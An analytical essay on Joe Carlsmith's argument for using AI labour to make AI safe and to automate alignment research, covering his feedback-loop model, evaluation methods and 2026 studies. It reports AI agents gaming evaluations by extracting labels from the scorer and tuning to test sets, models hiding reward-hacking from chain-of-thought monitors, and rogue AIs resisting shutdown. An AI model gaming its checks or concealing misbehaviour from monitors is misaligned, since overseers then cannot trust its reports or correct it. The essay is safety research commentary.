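# Joe Carlsmith's case for using AI to make AI safe and for automating alignment research

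## The two feedback loops and the model of AI safety behind them

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that do what their designers intend and, above all, do not seek power nobody meant them to have. AI companies increasingly use their own models to build the next ones, and people working on alignment without that help may not keep up. One response is to use AI for safety work too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "AI for AI safety" to mean strategies that rely centrally on future AI labour to handle the alignment problem, without first needing humans to make radical progress on alignment.

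Carlsmith worked from 2019 to October 2025 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, where he came to lead a team studying the likely impact of advanced AI. In February 2025 he began a series of essays called "How do we solve the alignment problem?", two of which make the case discussed here. In *AI for AI safety* (14 March 2025), he argues that AI labour is crucial to safety, and in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (30 April 2025), he asks whether the most important use of that labour, automating alignment research, can work. He wrote both while at Open Philanthropy, as his personal views. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to work on Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and conduct the company wants from the model. He explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), where he also said he still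 meant to finish the series. Its tenth essay came out on 19 March 2026, and his Substack listed no eleventh as of 31 July 2026.

### What counts as solving the problem

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith defines the problem and its solution in terms of two goals, Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, in which AIs that have "gone rogue" become the dominant actors on the planet and humans end up sidelined or dead. An AI goes rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, such as by resisting shutdown, misleading its makers or gathering unauthorised resources. Benefits means access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do, where "superintelligent" means vastly better than any human expert at practically every cognitive task. The alignment problem is that pursuing Benefits can compromise Safety.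 Solving it means building superintelligent agents and gaining access to their main benefits without losing control.

That bar is lower than it sounds, because Carlsmith does not ask for safety that lasts forever or for methods that keep working however capable AI becomes. He thinks the lower bar is enough because a developer who cleared it could get help from safe superintelligent AIs on the harder questions. He cares most about getting this kind of help with designing the next generation of AI, with governance and with deciding what to do next. The rest of his case builds on his view that AIs well short of superintelligence could provide much of this help.

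Carlsmith uses "elicitation" to mean getting an AI to do a task as well as it would if it were trying its best to do it in the desired way. An AI is "scheming" when it deliberately deceives or undermines its developers in pursuit of power. Carlsmith wrote a report on scheming in 2023 and calls it the version of the problem that worries him most. Elicitation can fail even when an AI isn't scheming, if nobody can tell good work from bad.

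### The frontier and the range

The framework behind *AI for AI safety* comes from the essay before it, *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, where Carlsmith offers what he calls a highly simplified toy model. He considers a single developer and measures the power of its AI systems on one scale, counting both what the systems can do and what the developer allows them to do. The capability frontier is the most powerful AI the developer has built or deployed. The safety range extends up to the most powerful AI it can build or deploy safely, and the goal is to keep the capability frontier within that range.

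Three abilities, the "security factors", decide whether the developer manages it:

- *Safety progress* pushes the range outward, for instance through better control of an AI's motivations or through limits on its options for rogue behaviour. It also makes a given level of capability cheaper to reach safely.
- *Risk evaluation* tracks where the frontier and the range lie and forecasts where the next step will put them. Its tools include tests for dangerous capabilities and safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a given system is safe enough to build or deploy.
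- *Capability restraint* is the ability to slow, steer or stop development when safety requires it. One company's caution counts, and so do agreements between companies and enforcement by governments.

Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave, parts of which are covered in slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a rather weak flashlight that shows where it is (risk evaluation). They also need the discipline to stand still until the path is clear (capability restraint). Even strong safety progress is of little use without both risk evaluation and capability restraint.

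The difficulty of the technical problem does not depend on any of these abilities. It depends on facts such as whether ordinary training tends to produce schemers. If the problem is easy, the safety range may extend so far that the capability frontier never gets near its limit. Carlsmith allows for this possibility, but his argument applies to harder versions of the problem.

Carlsmith acknowledges that the model leaves things out. Capability has many dimensions, risk comes in degrees, and a developer that could build something safely may still build it unsafely. I think the most important omission, on the model's own terms, is that the world has many developers, each with its own frontier and range, so one company's caution does not protect anyone from a careless rival.

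### How the loops work

AI labour can strengthen any of the security factors. Carlsmith thinks automated alignment research matters most, and the fifth essay sets its target, an "alignment MVP", meaning AI that safely does all the cognitive work of the field at least as well as the best human experts. He also suggests using AI to harden the world's software, which would make it more difficult for a rogue AI to escape or seize computing power. He thinks the general level of cybersecurity could change radically if AI can formally verify enough code, which means proving mathematically that the code has certain security properties. AI could also forecast the risks of a planned development. This task suits automation because outcomes give concrete, numerical feedback for training and grading the forecaster. Finally, AI could help rivals hold back together by finding deals both sides prefer and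 designing ways to verify that each side keeps its word.

These uses feed the AI safety feedback loop, which competes with the AI capabilities feedback loop. In the capabilities loop, developers use AI to build more capable AI, which is then better at building AI. In the bad case, this quickly pushes the frontier out of the safety range. In the safety loop, safe AI labour strengthens the security factors, which makes more capable AI safe to use, and that AI strengthens them further. Carlsmith says he probably first heard this framing from the researcher Carl Shulman.

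The safety loop can succeed by outpacing the capabilities loop, so that the range expands fast enough to stay ahead of the frontier. It can also succeed by restraining the capabilities loop, when AI-assisted evaluation and coordination lead developers to hold off. But Carlsmith notes in a footnote that if the frontier stops moving, safety work stops receiving better AI labour and the safety loop stalls. This is one reason he is interested in when to slow down, and in a possible "sweet spot" where AIs are already very useful for safety but cannot yet disempower humanity.

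Some invented numbers make the race concrete. As an illustration, put the frontier at 10 and let it grow 10% a month, and put the safety range at 14. If the range grows 2% a month, the frontier overtakes it when 10 × 1.10^t = 14 × 1.02^t, which gives t = ln(1.4) / ln(1.10/1.02), or about 4.5 months. Other growth rates give other dates:

| Frontier growth per month | Range growth per month | Frontier passes the range after |
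|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | about 4.5 months |
| 10% | 8% | about 18 months |
| 5% | 2% | about 11.6 months |
| 5% | 8% | never |

In this example, faster safety work or restraint alone buys time, but keeping the frontier inside the range permanently takes both. Poor risk evaluation reduces the margin. If the range is actually 12 when the developer believes it is 14, the frontier passes it after 2.4 months in the first case. The fixed percentages make the situation look better than it would be, for two reasons. In a real feedback loop, the frontier's growth rate would rise. And a frontier held to 5% growth supplies weaker AI labour, so the range might not keep growing at 8%.

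### The argument and its weakest joint

Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. AI labour will greatly speed up work on capabilities.
2. Safety work that relies on human labour alone will then fall behind, and on hard versions of the problem the frontier will leave the safety range.
3. Pauses long enough for human labour to catch up are hard to achieve.
4. So safety work needs AI labour too.

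The argument depends most on the premise about pauses. Someone who thinks humans must make the alignment progress first can accept all the claims about speed and still conclude that the world should stop and wait. Carlsmith's answer in the fourth essay is more a comparison of prospects than a proof. He is optimistic enough about automated alignment research, and worried enough about achieving something like a sustained global pause, to place "a large burden of proof" on any strategy that does without AI labour. He discusses restraint at length only in the tenth essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, and he holds that it remains extremely important even if automation works.

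A more modest argument holds even if long pauses turn out to be feasible. AI labour is productive, and if people can safely use it for safety work, refusing to do so slows that work relative to everything else. But even if safety work needs AI labour, neither version of the argument shows that AI can do the work safely and well enough to be useful. Carlsmith tries to show this in the fifth essay.

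### Evidence on each loop from 2026

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, has now gathered measurements relevant to the capabilities loop from inside a leading company. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. On the main measurement, a combined index of benchmark scores, growth had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). That factor fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

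The premise about speed requires AI to be causing the acceleration, which METR has judged rather than measured. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up. If the contributions are additive, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without that assistance, instead of twice the old pace. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. These findings support Carlsmith's first premise for one company, and mostly for tasks with clear answers.

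Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a notice at the top, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could accelerate other developers. In Carlsmith's terms, one security factor got in the way of another, because withholding knowledge that could speed up rivals made public risk evaluation worse. The position of the frontier can be uncertain even to evaluators with good access. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

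The best recent example of the safety loop is close to one Carlsmith named in advance. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem, a formal-methods firm, described how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Work of this kind has historically taken experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that automatically tests open-source software, and the proofs ran to 180 million lines.

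So AI labour can do at least one kind of safety-relevant work at a scale that human labour never reached. But 123 libraries are a small part of the software that would need to resist rogue AI, and the project covers only half of the loop, since nobody has shown that the proofs made a more capable model safe to deploy. Anthropic's researchers were also motivated by the fact that AI can now easily find and exploit software bugs, so some of this hardening only restores security that earlier advances in AI had weakened. METR could measure the acceleration of the capability frontier, but the verification project gives no comparable number for the safety range.

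### Do the categories fit the problem?

That last example, in which one advance in AI moves both the frontier and the range, touches on an objection from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. In comments under *AI for AI safety*, he wrote that the essay describes the debate about using AI for safety well but the real difficulties poorly. His main example was Carlsmith's list of core objections: that people will fail to evaluate the AIs' work, that AIs will selectively sabotage safety work, and that any AI able to help much could also disempower humanity. Wentworth agreed that the objections people raise fall into these clusters, but he argued that social dynamics shape a debate and that its clusters need not match the ways future AIs will go wrong.

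He also questioned the toy model. "Safety range" could mean what a company could safely deploy if it did everything right, or what it could safely deploy given how companies actually behave, and the two may differ widely. He asked why anyone should treat the frontier and the range as separate quantities when they are plainly not independent. One could just as well track the frontier and the gap between the two. Separating them would make sense if most interventions moved only one, but he thought that was false.

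Carlsmith conceded that the series risks being too anchored on the existing discourse, and agreed that it is generally better to ask how a strategy might fail than which objections people raise. He then asked Wentworth what substantive consideration the list had missed. As for the model, he said he had named several of these complications in the earlier essay, and had tried richer versions but preferred the simple one. He granted that frontier and range are not independent, but it seemed natural to him to think of risk as rising with capability and of safety as having to keep up.

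Carlsmith has the stronger case on the core argument, which depends only on the claim that the gap closes when AI labour speeds up capabilities but not safety. That claim is the same whether one tracks two lines or one line and a gap. Wentworth's point has more force against particular projects, because safety research that also makes AI more capable moves both lines, and calling it "safety progress" does not show whether the gap grew. Carlsmith lists this worry in a footnote as one of the practical risks of the whole approach.

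## What is to be automated, and how each kind of research is checked

### The alignment MVP

An "alignment MVP" is an AI that can safely match the best human alignment researchers. The name comes from Jan Leike, who was working on alignment at OpenAI in 2022 when he proposed a "minimum viable product" for the field. In business, the term means the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Leike reasoned that people might never find a complete solution to alignment themselves but could still build an AI good enough to help them find one. He also thought that judging an idea is often easier than coming up with it, and much of the later debate is about whether that holds for alignment.

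OpenAI made a version of this its official plan the following year. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and set a deadline of four years. AI systems would help people judge the work of other AI systems, which would provide a training signal on tasks too hard for humans to evaluate. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. According to the introduction to AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), once the team had a trustworthy automated researcher, it would use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, and Leike moved to Anthropic.

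In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith defends the goal of building an alignment MVP by comparing two paths to an aligned superintelligence. On the humans-only path, people do all the research, while on the MVP path they first build an alignment MVP and then finish the job with its help. An aligned superintelligence would itself count as an alignment MVP, and weaker systems plausibly would too, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build an MVP. They could then finish the job, because the MVP's research would be at least as good as their own. The MVP path therefore works wherever the humans-only path does, and it might also work in some cases where people alone would fail.

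Carlsmith adds in a footnote that the hope of succeeding where humans would fail makes most sense if the MVP is at least somewhat better than the best human researchers, since one that is merely more efficient would bring speed but not deeper insight. He also notes that someone could think nearly all the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence lies in building the MVP. He doubts this because he expects superintelligent abilities to create distinctive problems.

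The argument ranks the two paths without showing that either one works. As Carlsmith reads them, many opponents of automated alignment research don't insist that humans do everything, but object that a trustworthy MVP would take more human progress on alignment than its advocates are planning for. The comparison doesn't answer that objection, because building such an MVP could be easier than aligning a superintelligence and still be too hard to finish in time.

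Having an alignment MVP also differs from what Carlsmith calls "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of the research. An MVP may be safe partly because people supervise it, and in principle this could remain true of AIs well above human level. Supervision need not slow the work much. People could review research as the AIs produce it and step in only when they find a problem, provided they find it early enough to matter.

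### Why evaluation matters

Carlsmith worries more about failing to elicit alignment research from AIs safely than about AIs remaining unable to do it. He thinks AIs that could take control from humans could probably also do alignment research at the level of top human researchers, not least because they would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for themselves. For most of the essay, he considers how elicitation could fail with AIs that are not scheming against their developers.

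A developer who can tell good research from bad can train an AI directly on that judgement. Even without such training, the developer can adjust the AI, see whether its work improves and try again. When the judgement is unreliable, Carlsmith expects failures such as these:

- *Sycophancy*: the AI produces work that plays to the biases and flaws of its evaluators, who wrongly approve of it.
- *Reward-hacking*: the AI gets a good evaluation by cheating, for example by bypassing the tests meant to check its code.
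- *Cluelessness*: the evaluators can't tell what to think of the work.

None of these problems is unique to alignment. Reward-hacking already occurs on the kinds of coding tasks that capabilities research depends on, and anyone hoping to automate drug discovery or business strategy also needs to evaluate fuzzy work. Carlsmith finds this somewhat reassuring, because companies have strong commercial reasons to solve evaluation problems, and until they do, the same problems slow the AI capabilities feedback loop.

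Carlsmith acknowledges that this comfort has limits. A reward hack in capabilities research may ruin a training run, which the company can repeat, but a flaw in a safety case could lead to a catastrophe that leaves no chance to try again. Solutions could also come too late. Companies might spend most of a period of explosive AI progress automating capabilities research before they turn to biology. Or they might get good work in fuzzy domains only by training much more powerful AIs on crisp metrics until the skills carry over, and those AIs would be more likely to scheme.

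### Judging the work and judging its source

Someone who wants to know whether a new string theory textbook is accurate can read it and try to understand the physics, which is output-focused evaluation. They can also look into the book's peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it, which is process-focused evaluation.

Most real judgements combine evaluating an output with evaluating the process that produced it. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob is unlikely to be able to invent a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Purely output-focused evaluation is rare, but Carlsmith suggests factorization as a possible example. If someone claims that the prime factors of 3,233 are 53 and 61, anyone can check by multiplying them,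 whoever supplied the numbers.

This mixture is why an AI's research can be harder to judge than a colleague's research of the same quality. Carlsmith argues that researchers usually have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good work. They may not have that evidence about an AI, so they have to examine its work more thoroughly. If humans could solve alignment alone, they must be able to recognise good alignment research, but that ability may not fully carry over to research by AIs.

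Even honest human experts disagree about which alignment research is good. Carlsmith quotes the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that people had argued for ten years over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another prominent researcher, without settling the question. If experts can't agree on which human work is best, "top-human-level" is a poorly defined target for training.

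Carlsmith uses "scalable oversight" for methods in which AIs amplify people's ability to evaluate. These methods belong mainly to output-focused evaluation. In debate, AIs argue about a question before a judge, who is human at first. Decomposition splits an evaluation into smaller tasks that people and AIs handle separately. Developers can also write principles for AI evaluators to follow, or pay for a few very careful evaluations and train cheaper AIs to reproduce the verdicts.

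How far these methods can go is unknown. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online crowd workers could evaluate new research in string theory, no matter how finely the task was divided or how many AI debates they heard. He also mentions a 2020 experiment by the research group Ought, in which splitting up coding tasks was less efficient than giving each task to one person. But evaluating an alignment MVP's research would be easier than the crowd workers' task, because experts would be judging work at about their own level.

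The main process-focused methods are behavioural study and transparency. In behavioural study, whether to trust an AI depends on generalisation, meaning how an AI that does well on work people can check will behave on work they can't. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train an AI on level 1, see how well it does on level 2, and treat the result as evidence about level 3. This assumes that the step from level 2 to level 3 resembles the step from level 1 to level 2, which people can't check directly because they can't grade level 3.

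Transparency methods examine an AI's internal workings or written reasoning for signs of what it is trying to do. In the extreme case, a developer could see that an AI was trying its hardest to produce the research people wanted, and so give that research some credit without being able to evaluate it. Weaker findings, such as ruling out certain kinds of deception, also help. A scheming AI could manipulate its behaviour and perhaps its internal states, so relying on evidence from either depends on detecting or preventing scheming.

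### Three kinds of domain

How far anyone needs these methods depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith sorts domains by how people evaluate work in them:

- *Number go up*: the main question is whether a crisp, quantitative metric improved. His standard example is cross-entropy loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts internet text.
- *Normal science*: evaluators ask less crisp questions, such as whether an experiment was informative, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. They can draw on experiments, on formal methods such as mathematical proof, or on both. Physics and biology belong here, and so does mathematics.
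- *Conceptual research*: evaluators can't rely mainly on experiments or formal methods at the time they need a verdict. They have to think and argue. His standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate.

A lot of alignment research is normal science, which Carlsmith calls empirical alignment research. One of his examples is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became notably misaligned. Another is *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), in which Baker and colleagues trained a model not to show bad intentions in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and found that this hid its reward-hacking without removing it. Other researchers can repeat experiments like these, vary them and test rival explanations.

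Carlsmith's examples of conceptual alignment research include *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), in which Hubinger and colleagues analysed how training might produce a model that pursues a different goal from the one its designers trained it on. He also lists *Logical Induction* (2016), in which Garrabrant and colleagues tried to formalise how to reason about mathematical claims whose truth is unknown.

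Carlsmith expects empirical alignment research to be about as checkable as biology or physics because it shares what he thinks made those sciences successful. Ideas in biology and physics have to fit a rich body of data, and experts have reached wide agreement over time. He thinks fields where ideas are harder to test against data are also harder to evaluate. For instance, neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

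On this measure, alignment researchers are unusually well placed. They can examine a model's behaviour and internals directly and run experiments at the speed of computers. Their experiments often need much less computing power than capabilities research does. But Carlsmith notes that if ordinary pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, turned out to produce schemers, researchers might have to test many alternatives, which would take a great deal of computing power.

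Capabilities research is even easier to evaluate, because so much of it aims to improve a numerical measure. It also needs the judgement of normal science, for example in choosing which experiments to run. Alignment researchers have numerical measures too, such as how often a model flatters its user or cheats on a test. But the experiment by Baker and colleagues is a reason to trust such measures less, because a count of bad intentions in the model's written reasoning would have fallen while the cheating continued. A lower loss on new text means that the model predicts text better, which is what capabilities researchers wanted, whereas a lower rate of visible misbehaviour may only mean that the model hides it better.

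The record of conceptual research is weaker. Carlsmith believes that philosophy and politics have made progress, but he sees widespread disagreements in both that are very hard to resolve. To automate this research, evaluators don't need to settle those disagreements. They only need to recognise work as good as the best humans produce. Philosophers often agree that an argument is new or an objection is forceful while rejecting each other's conclusions. Carlsmith still sees the lack of consensus as a reason for pessimism. But he noted in 2025 that AI models were already better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and that conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments. Conceptual research may be no harder to automate, even if it is harder to check.

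### Cases that test the categories

Carlsmith classifies research by the methods available for evaluating it, regardless of the kind of thinking that produced it. He does not count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, although it was a conceptual breakthrough in the ordinary sense, because physicists could check the mathematics and compare the predictions with observation. Similarly, an AI's radically new theory of how neural networks form goals would count as empirical alignment research if people could test its predictions in time.

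Carlsmith counts *AI safety via debate* (2018), in which Irving and colleagues proposed debate, as conceptual work because researchers at the time had to assess most of the idea by thinking about it. He says the same proposal would have counted as empirical if people could have tested it right away. As language models improved, researchers could have them argue for true and false answers and measure whether judges found the truth. The conceptual share of alignment research can therefore shrink as AI advances, but this helps only if the tests become possible before a developer has to act on the idea.

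A safety case is harder to classify as empirical or conceptual. A developer might have one experiment showing that a model behaves well in simulated offices, another finding no sign of deception in its internals, and a third in which monitors caught most attempts at sabotage. Each result is empirical. Whether they show that the model is safe enough to deploy depends on how the evidence fits together and on which dangers nobody tested for. Carlsmith accepts that judging this is at least partly a conceptual project, but he points out that the same is true of safety cases in aviation and nuclear energy, which seem quite empirical. The comparison is fair about the kind of reasoning involved, but aviation engineers know from decades of accidents which dangers to include, and builders of a new kind of AI have no comparable record.

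### What a proof checker leaves to judgement

Formal checking has advanced quickly since Carlsmith wrote. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns how densely spheres can be packed, took people about 20 work-years. In 2026, an Anthropic project used AI to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, generating 13 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

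On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 open problems. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more Lean versions of the proofs. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. None of the three had Lean code, and Lean would have rejected a proof that relied on the mistake.

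What Lean certifies is that a proof establishes the formal statement in the code. Someone still has to check that this statement means what the paper says. Xena illustrates the problem with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false when a = b = c = 0 and n = 3. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. This mistake would show up when every attempt at a proof failed. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

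The release itself has some gaps of this kind, although OpenAI never said that the code always covered a paper's main result. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper.

Some statements take far more effort to check than others. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) cites a major result in the release about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard library definition, which leaves little room for error. By contrast, the AI company Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's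 author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. By mid-November, people had not yet made the comparison for many of the OpenAI papers, though the author saw no reason to expect it to fail.

Speed can make this worse. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome what AI can do for formal proof but warn that a rushed and badly organised effort would probably do lasting damage.

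In alignment, the main difficulty is often writing the right statement to prove. Carlsmith doesn't count computer-checkable theorems as conceptual research, and he thinks AIs may one day produce many useful ones. But he observes that much of the value of today's formal alignment work is supposed to come from defining an intuitive idea, such as agency, in mathematical terms, and a proof checker can't confirm that the definition captures the idea. An expert can quickly spot the stray zero in the Fermat example because mathematicians agree on what a natural number is, but alignment researchers don't agree on what makes something an agent. They would still dispute the definition even if a proof about agents were flawless.

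## Whether checkable research can help automate the rest

When neither a computer nor an experiment can check a definition of agency, someone has to decide whether to trust the AI that proposed it. Carlsmith thinks the checkable part of alignment research can help with that decision. His argument assumes, for the time being, that the AIs are not scheming:

1. Developers can automate empirical alignment research first, because experiments help people tell whether it is any good.
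2. They can then do a huge amount of it, and use it to improve the methods by which people judge AI work and decide which AIs to trust.
3. Better methods will make it safe to automate conceptual alignment research as well.

The argument also depends on the early steps requiring little new conceptual research. Carlsmith assumes that the full path to safe superintelligence will require a good deal of it, including threat models and strategies that people will have to evaluate without being able to test them. If building an alignment MVP required as much, people would need AI help with conceptual research before they had an AI fit to provide it. He is cautiously optimistic that it doesn't, and that it mainly requires much more empirical research of the kind people already do.

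This can sound circular, but Carlsmith argues that people wouldn't necessarily have to do much physics to create an AI that can automate physics research. Similarly, he thinks a solution to alignment requires AIs that can reason about ethics as well as humans do, but that humans may not need to make much progress in ethics to build them.

The comparison shows that the plan isn't circular in principle. It helps less with evaluation, because developers can test an AI physicist against many settled results, whereas conceptual alignment research has few. Carlsmith allows that building an MVP may require conceptual advances after all. Many of his proposed experiments are ways to work around the shortage of settled answers.

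### Experiments with known answers

In most of these experiments, the experimenters already know the answer to a question. They hide it from a judge and measure whether AI help leads the judge to it, as experiments on debate can do. In another version, researchers keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other specialities to reproduce them with the model's help. Success would show that scalable oversight can help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone.

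Conceptual fields have fewer known answers that researchers can withhold to test oversight, but Carlsmith suggests several substitutes. Researchers could use narrow philosophical questions where experts agree. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI help lets those people spot them. For forecasting, they could use events that happened after a model's training data ends. They could also build a small simulated civilisation, ask AIs to predict its future, and run it forward to check the predictions.

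Other experiments would study whether an AI is reliable on tasks people can't check. Researchers could test whether skill on easy problems carries over to harder ones. They could also train an AI on a leading researcher's past work and study whether it keeps working at that person's level. Carlsmith calls the prospects of such imitation a very open question, but if it worked, it would be a fast way to get an alignment MVP. He thinks that with enough automated labour, researchers could run enormous sets of behavioural tests and have AIs look for the principles that predict the results.

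All of this would produce evidence, but mostly about known kinds of error, because someone has to think of a mistake before planting it. Even if a method catches 95% of planted mistakes, its success may not generalise to mistakes nobody has thought of.

### What automated researchers have done so far

In spring 2026, a team at Anthropic reported a direct test of the first premise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents an open problem in alignment: how to train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for human supervisors and the strong one for an AI that knows more than they do. The team scored each method by the "performance gap recovered":

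PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (student's score if trained on correct labels − weak teacher's score)

A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

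The agents' best method also worked on datasets of mathematics and coding problems, but another method worked on mathematics and failed on coding. Wen and colleagues tried one of the other leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they failed to get a strong enough signal from the model, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used to find them.

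The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On the coding problems, some ran the code to see which answers were right, though the task was to learn from the weak model's labels. Others extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Because agents could submit as often as they liked, they were partly tuning to the test set, so 0.97 may overstate how well the method works.

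A follow-up from August 2026 guarded against this more carefully. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents never saw the test questions, and one benchmark for each failure stayed hidden from them entirely. Their top method improved on the untrained model's score on that hidden benchmark in all ten cases, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method to get a better score by chance, but none of the methods the team reported came from cheating.

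For comparison, 28 researchers experienced in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The check for damage to the models' general abilities was also loose, reliably catching only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

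Another experiment resembles the AI safety feedback loop. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit, and the team did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

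These results support the first premise more strongly than anything available when Carlsmith wrote, but only for the easiest part of empirical research. Both studies used a numerical score to decide which method was best. Carlsmith's premise also covers work where researchers must decide what to measure and what a surprising result means. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting.

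It is less clear how much direction the agents need. Clark (2026) wrote of the first study in *Import AI 454* that the true question is when machines will propose their own research directions effectively, since proposing them was the only meaningful role left to humans. Wen's agents did much better when people gave each one a different broad direction. In the later study, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own, although people had still chosen the failures and the benchmarks.

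### Whether the research makes AI easier to trust

For the second premise to hold, research has to improve not only scores but also people's ability to tell how an AI will behave where they can't check its work. Findings from 2026 on this are mixed.

The agents' methods held up in new situations. Chen and colleagues had an AI auditor invent new scenarios to draw out each kind of bad behaviour, and the trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every case. Audit results also improved as benchmark scores rose. But when the agents optimised only one benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't generalise, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark could have chosen the wrong training method.

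Wen and colleagues found that even a test on new problems can mislead. In mathematics and coding, some of their agents' methods scored well by exploiting patterns in the data, such as the most common answer to a mathematics problem often being right. These methods also did well on problems the team had set aside to test generalisation, which in coding were harder. This is a problem for Carlsmith's proposal to train on easy tasks and test on harder ones, because an AI could pass the harder test by the same shortcut and then fail on tasks that nobody can grade.

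Neither study tested whether interpretability, which examines a model's internal workings, helps people decide how far to trust a model. Carlsmith isn't sure how much a huge amount of expert-level interpretability research would achieve, but he guesses that it would plausibly help "quite a lot". The resulting tools might still give only a partial view of what a model is trying to do. The second premise can be true even if the tools are limited in this way, but defending the third would then require explaining how such tools make it safe to rely on research that nobody can check.

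### Errors that reviewers would miss

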